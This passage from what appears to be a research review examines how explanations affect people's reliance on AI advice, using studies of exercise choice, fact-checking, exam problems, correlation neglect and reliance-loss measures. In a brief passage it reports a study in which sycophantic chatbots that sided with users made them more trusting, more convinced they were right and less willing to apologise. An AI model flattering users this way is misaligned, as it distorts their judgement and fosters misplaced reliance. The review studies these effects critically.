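   difference = weight of the criterion × (fit of the suggested exercise − fit of the predicted choice)

Criteria with a difference of zero are left out. A positive difference favours pilates and a negative one favours resistance training.
4. A language model describes the remaining differences in words, writing that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for Natalie's flexibility.

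In the experiment, 628 people chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 with whatever support their group received, and then for five more without help. The simulated AI was right about 71% of the time, while people working alone chose the best exercise about 30% of the time. The table shows how well participants did on the last five characters, adjusted for how well they had done on the first five. It also shows how often they accepted wrong suggestions while they had the AI.

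| Support during the 14 middle cases | Right answers afterwards, without AI | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation of the suggestion | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 43% | 59% |

People who had read contrasts with the predicted choice did significantly better on their own afterwards than people who had read ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). The gain was 8 percentage points, or 0.4 more right answers out of five. While they had the AI, 56% of their choices were right, which was not significantly less than the 58% for people who read ordinary explanations.

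Participants in this group only read an explanation and chose an answer, with the AI's suggestion in front of them. Those who had to answer first, and then read an explanation that addressed that specific answer, learned no more. Their 43% did not differ significantly from either the 47% or the 39%. This agrees with Gajos and Mamykina's second experiment, in which deciding first also failed to produce learning. But the results complicate their theory that people learn when they have to reach the conclusion themselves, because here people learned even though the AI had given them the conclusion. Apparently, an explanation that addresses the mistake a reader is likely to make can be enough for learning.

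Participation may still help people learn. No experiment has compared a contrastive explanation with an explanation that leaves out the recommendation, so nobody knows which teaches more or whether a combination would teach more than either. Reading a contrastive explanation may also make people think. A user who had resistance training in mind for Natalie sees that idea on the screen next to a reason against it, and has to make sense of the disagreement. The design seems to let users skip typing in an answer, but they may still need to have one in mind.

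It is also uncertain how much the prediction contributed. After seeing contrasts with a predicted choice, participants answered 47% of questions correctly, compared with 41% after contrasts with a random exercise, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random alternative from a list of seven sensible exercises is often reasonable, so the contrast could still be instructive. In medicine, a random alternative would usually be absurd, so a good prediction might matter more. Predictions tailored to each person might also work better than the single model of the average layperson used here.

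The comparisons with the group that had no AI call for more caution than those between the explanations. The researchers excluded participants with AI support who were right less than 20% of the time or who chose the same exercise in more than half of the tasks, but they describe no such rule for people without AI. If weak performers remained only in that group, its 32% understates what people learn from practice alone. The final test also followed immediately, so it is unknown whether any of the skill would last a month or help an accountant whose system has been switched off.

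Participants in this experiment who decided first felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the AI than those who read either of the other contrasts, a drawback that the learning results don't show. They felt they had less choice than people who saw the AI's answer from the start, even though they made every decision themselves before the AI said anything. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that an AI that criticises each answer afterwards can seem like a micromanager.

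None of the contrasts helped people reject wrong suggestions, partly because of how the researchers constructed the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the wrong exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose, and the software compared this with their next most likely wrong choice. Participants therefore read reasons to prefer the more tempting of two bad options. Some would have chosen it anyway, but the AI still did harm, since people with its support found the best exercise in only 14% of these cases, while people without AI found it in 29%. A participant could still finish the session better at choosing exercises alone after accepting more than half of the AI's mistakes.

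## Whether learning, independence and favourable attitudes go with appropriate reliance

The exercise experiment shows that learning does not guarantee appropriate reliance. None of the experiments described so far both varied how much users help produce an explanation and measured all four of information gain, independence, reuse intention and attitude. Such an experiment may not exist yet. The best available evidence comes from studies that measured two or three of these outcomes, often with people who only read explanations.

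### Trusting the AI and checking its evidence

People who say they trust an AI follow its advice more often. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The AI was right about half of the claims. Participants saw each verdict and how certain the AI was, and could open the two documents the verdict was based on. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the level of certainty, and a third read no reasons. For each claim, participants chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

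Participants who reported more trust used the AI's verdicts more often (r = 0.425). They also based their decisions more often on its explanations (r = 0.26) and less often on the documents (r = −0.29). The researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have trusted the AI because they had found its verdicts convincing.

The correlation of 0.425 combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so it doesn't show whether people who trusted the AI more made better decisions. Suppose a trusting loan officer accepts 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, while a sceptical one accepts 60% and 20%. Both accept right advice 40 percentage points more often than wrong advice, but which of them makes better decisions depends on how often the AI is right.

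| How often the AI is right | Trusting officer's good decisions | Sceptical officer's good decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 76% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 82% | 64% |

Warren and colleagues report a negative correlation between trust and agreement with the AI within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), but a positive correlation overall. This could happen if the groups differed greatly in trust and agreement, but they did not differ significantly in either. The three figures may instead be correlations between trust and use of the documents, because they average −0.29, which is the overall correlation between those two measures.

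Participants found explanations more helpful when they included reasons for the verdict, but the reasons made no detectable difference to how well they chose which verdicts to use. People who read reasons rated the explanations' helpfulness at 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for people who saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty. People given reasons used 76.1% of the right verdicts and 39.5% of the wrong ones, a gap of about 37 points. The gap was about the same for people without reasons, who used 72.8% of the right verdicts and 35.5% of the wrong ones.

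The reasons did reduce how much people checked. Without them, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 57% of those who read reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who read reasons for the certainty. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents kept the explanations from causing overreliance. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every group had the documents.

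*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a similar shift in attention. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation of the AI's recommendation and less at the shift plan they had to decide on. Participants broadly welcomed the explanations, and four of them linked explanations to greater trust or willingness to act. But explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the recommendations or how confident they were.

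### Feeling informed and spotting wrong answers

Explanations often improve understanding without improving trust. In the Delft loan study, explanations made the AI seem more understandable but did not significantly raise belief in its competence. Users who understand the AI better might also be better at rejecting its mistakes, but feeling that they understand it is weak evidence that they can do so.

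In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough maths and science to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were correct, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

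The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, which is the text the model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The other two groups read explanations that a different model had written afterwards, which argued for the answer in one group and both for and against it in the other.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Explanations that participants found helpful |
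|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 64.0% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 72.4% |

"Helpful" here means that the explanation helped participants understand how the AI had reached its answer. Arguments for the answer were rated most helpful, although the model that wrote them had played no part in solving the problem. People who read them also accepted wrong answers most often. The reasoning trace was rated least helpful, but people who read it showed the largest gap between accepting right answers and accepting wrong ones.

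The contrast is sharper among people who saw reasoning traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones (derived from the published rates). When they found it unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. People may have taken a trace they couldn't follow as a sign that something was wrong. But they rated the traces after judging the answer, so they may also have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

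Arguments for and against showed the opposite pattern. Participants judged 64.0% of answers correctly when they found these arguments helpful and 50.9% when they did not. A feeling of understanding may be a better sign of correct judgement when the explanation includes reasons to doubt the answer, though the 50.9% figure comes from only about a quarter of that group's judgements.

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support the clear division they draw between the two-sided arguments, which they conclude helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the other explanations, which they conclude only made people more accepting regardless of correctness. The reasoning trace widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers just as much as the two-sided arguments did, and only the one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers above the level without an explanation.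 The main text reports no significance tests. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% with two-sided arguments is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Testing what people know avoids overconfident self-ratings, but people who can foresee an AI's predictions, as CoExplain's editors could, won't necessarily reject the wrong predictions.

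### Hearing one's own reason back

A user who supplies a reason may see it repeated in the AI's explanation and take it as confirmation. Kong, Lyu and colleagues study this problem in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), which MIT announced in Zewe's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (30 November 2026). Correlation neglect means treating two overlapping pieces of evidence as independent, and so counting the shared part twice.

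Suppose a loan officer first thinks a baker is as likely to repay as to default. She then learns that he had no income for two months because he was moving, and she now thinks repayment is three times as likely as default, a 75% chance. She types the information about the move into the software, which has no other information, and it also reports 75%. If she treats this as an independent opinion, she multiplies the odds (3 × 3 = 9 to 1) and becomes 90% sure he will repay, although she has learned nothing new.

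It gets worse if the AI has its own evidence against the loan. The table applies only if the officer has judged her evidence correctly and the AI combines it correctly with its own.

| The AI's own evidence | AI's estimate, using her reason | Her conclusion if she counts her reason twice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 1 (75%) | 9 to 1 (90%) |
| Halves the odds of repayment | 1.5 to 1 (60%) | 4.5 to 1 (82%) |
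| Cuts the odds to a quarter | 0.75 to 1 (43%) | 2.25 to 1 (69%) |

In the last row, the evidence as a whole points to default, but the officer still expects the baker to repay. In the middle row, evidence against the loan makes her more confident in it. She would do best to adopt the AI's estimate, since it already includes everything she knows. The software could also show her the estimate it would have made without her note. In the last row, that would be odds of 0.25 to 1, or 20%, and multiplying those odds by her own 3 to 1 gives the right answer of 0.75 to 1.

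Kong and colleagues describe such judgements with logarithms of odds, which people can add instead of multiplying the odds. For someone who ignores the overlap completely, the rule is

combined log-odds = own log-odds + β × AI's log-odds

where β is trust, the weight she gives the AI's evidence. At β = 1 she gives it full weight. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. In this model, the AI's help makes her less accurate than she would be alone if λ is above 1 − β/2 and the AI knows too little that is new. With full trust and an overlap of 90%, for example, the AI's evidence must be at least 80% as informative as her own before its help improves her decisions.

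Distrust can therefore make the officer's confidence more accurate, but only in some cases. If she gives the AI about a quarter of full weight (β = 0.285), her confidence in the first row of the table falls from 90% to 80%, closer to the correct 75%. In the last row, it rises from 69% to 73%, further from the correct 43%, because she discounts the AI's new evidence as well as the repetition.

Double counting affects yes-or-no decisions less than confidence, mostly making people surer of decisions they would have made anyway. By the paper's formula, someone with full trust who would be right 76% of the time alone drops to about 75% in the worst case. The added confidence still matters because an officer who is 90% sure is less likely to ask a colleague or check the file again.

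Numerical estimates suffer more. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for the expected squared error of someone who double counts:

expected error = 1/T + 2λτ/T²

Here τ is the precision of the AI's evidence and T is the total precision that the person believes she has, from her prior knowledge, her own evidence and the AI's. If these three precisions are 1, 4 and 2, T is 7. Without the AI, her expected error would be 1/5 = 0.200. Using the AI's evidence reduces this to 0.143 if all of it is new to her (λ = 0), but raises it to 0.224 if none of it is (λ = 1).

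Kong and colleagues applied their model to data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered alone, then consulted one of two language models and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
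| Accuracy of the AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Estimated overlap with people's evidence | 0.071 | 0.127 |
| Change in accuracy with simulated trust calibration | +2.6 points | −1.4 points |

Across both models, participants' accuracy rose from 61.2% when working alone to 82.4% with the AI's help. Their main problem was relying too little on the AI, not double counting. They gave the AI's evidence an estimated weight of 0.285, and the data ruled out their ignoring overlap entirely. But there was so little overlap that the experiment could hardly have revealed much double counting. Participants also didn't supply reasons for the AI to repeat. The danger of double counting for users who help produce an explanation is therefore a prediction from the model, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

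The estimate of trust also calls for caution. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence on a question by how often the model answered it correctly over up to 50 attempts. Participants saw one conversation and never learned this figure, so they may have given the AI's evidence a low weight partly because they didn't know its strengths. The simulated rule, which used the figure, followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, while people followed it in 70%. With Llama, the rule did worse than people, probably because people could read the model's argument and notice when it was poor.

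Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) describes a possible remedy: an interface that warns users when their reasoning overlaps with the AI's and suggests consulting other sources. Software that collects users' reasons could do this easily because it has a record of what they typed.

People may also return to an AI system because it repeats their own views. In a study published in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford had more than 2,400 people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots that did or didn't tend to side with them. According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), people found the agreeable chatbots more trustworthy and became more likely to rely on them in future. They also grew more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. The study doesn't measure appropriate reliance, because personal conflicts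 rarely have a single correct answer.

Users of *LIMEADE* (2020) who gave more advice were also more eager to use it again. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but users rated it somewhat lower. A company that keeps whichever design users most want to reuse could therefore end up with one that leads to more overreliance.

### Relying too little and relying in the wrong cases

An independent user can go wrong by rejecting too much advice or by rejecting the wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates the two by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who draws the best possible conclusions from the available information. For each case, she chooses between the person's own answer and the AI's. The method uses four scores:

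- *R*, the ideal decision-maker's score
- *R₀*, the score from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is better
- *Rᵐ*, the best score she could get if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person does
- *B*, the real person's score

The losses are then

reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) ÷ (*R* − *R₀*)

discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R₀*)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by *R* − *R₀* gives it as a share of what a perfect combination of person and AI could gain over the better of the two alone.

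The loan officers in the opening example show why the distinction is useful, because they became more independent but made worse decisions. They disagreed with the AI in 60 cases, and the AI was right in 40 of them. If the files contain enough information to tell when the AI is right, an ideal officer would switch to the AI's answer in exactly those 40 cases and get all 60 right.

| | Finished explanation | Explanation that officers help produce |
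|---|---|---|
| Times officers switched to the AI's answer | 29 | 18 |
| Right decisions | 39 | 34 |
| Most right decisions possible with that many switches | 49 | 38 |
| Decisions lost by switching too seldom | 11 | 22 |
| Decisions lost by switching in the wrong cases | 10 | 4 |

Always following the AI would give 40 right decisions, so *R* − *R₀* is 20. Reliance loss doubles from 0.55 with the finished explanation to 1.10 when officers take part, while discrimination loss falls from 0.50 to 0.20. Part of this fall is automatic, since someone who switches less has fewer chances to switch in the wrong case. Officers who switched in 29 cases picked at random would have lost about 19 decisions this way, and those who switched in 18 would have lost 12. Officers actually lost about half as many as chance with the finished explanation and a third as many when they took part.

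Taking part therefore made these officers somewhat better at choosing which advice to follow, even though they made worse decisions overall. The bank could not have seen this improvement from the number of right decisions alone. It might do better to keep the design and tell the officers how often the AI is right than to go back to the finished explanation.

The framework also changes the interpretation of real experiments. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, which Bansal and colleagues attributed to overreliance. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the avoidable loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions,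 and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

By contrast, in Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from consulting the people's answers. Telling people the AI's accuracy helped them more than highlighting words in the review. Reliance loss was similar in both cases, but discrimination loss was smaller when people knew the AI's accuracy.

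These results depend on how much the ideal decision-maker could know. When every case is different, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right in cases exactly like a given one. The main reanalysis assumes that the ideal decision-maker could learn the outcomes in the data from the cases, which makes her look better than anyone could be and can exaggerate discrimination loss. In the loan example, if nothing in the files distinguished good advice from bad, the best anyone could do would be to follow the AI every time, and there would be no discrimination loss. A more cautious calculation, which groups similar cases together, led to the same conclusions.

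In their model, Kong and colleagues attribute reliance loss to too little trust and discrimination loss to ignoring overlap. Telling users how accurate an AI is may correct their trust, but an officer wouldn't learn from it that the reason on her screen is one she entered herself.

### Different measures of the same behaviour

Studies of these outcomes are hard to compare because researchers use the same words for different measures. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By this definition, people who saw only the answer did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for those who read arguments in its favour. But people who saw only the answer accepted a smaller share of the wrong answers (54.2%) than those who read the arguments (58.0%). The arguments led people to accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and the additional right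 answers lowered the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

The fact-checking study's questionnaire has two interpretations. Warren and colleagues treat its scores as a measure of trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation of 0.425 but treats the scale, which covers intentions as well as beliefs, as a measure of "subjective reliance". If the scale measures subjective reliance, the correlation mostly shows that people who said they would rely on the AI had done so, and it is weaker evidence that believing the AI is dependable changes behaviour.

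Studies also differ in what they count as rejecting advice. A participant in the fact-checking study who chose to do more research might have thought the AI was wrong, or only that she needed more information. Doing more research on a correct verdict takes time but need not lead to a mistake, whereas a loan officer who rejects correct advice makes a bad decision. The fact-checking study and most of the false-trust study did not record participants' first answers, so their acceptance rates can't be compared with measures that count only initial disagreements with the AI.

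People can look more or less reliant in the same data, depending on the measure. In ChatBench, participants gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, by the model's estimate, yet switched to GPT-4o's answer in 70% of disagreements. The weight measures how strongly their answers responded to differences in the AI's accuracy from question to question, not how often they deferred to it. Comparing that weight with another study's switching rate would therefore make the two studies' participants seem to differ, when the difference may come only from the measures.
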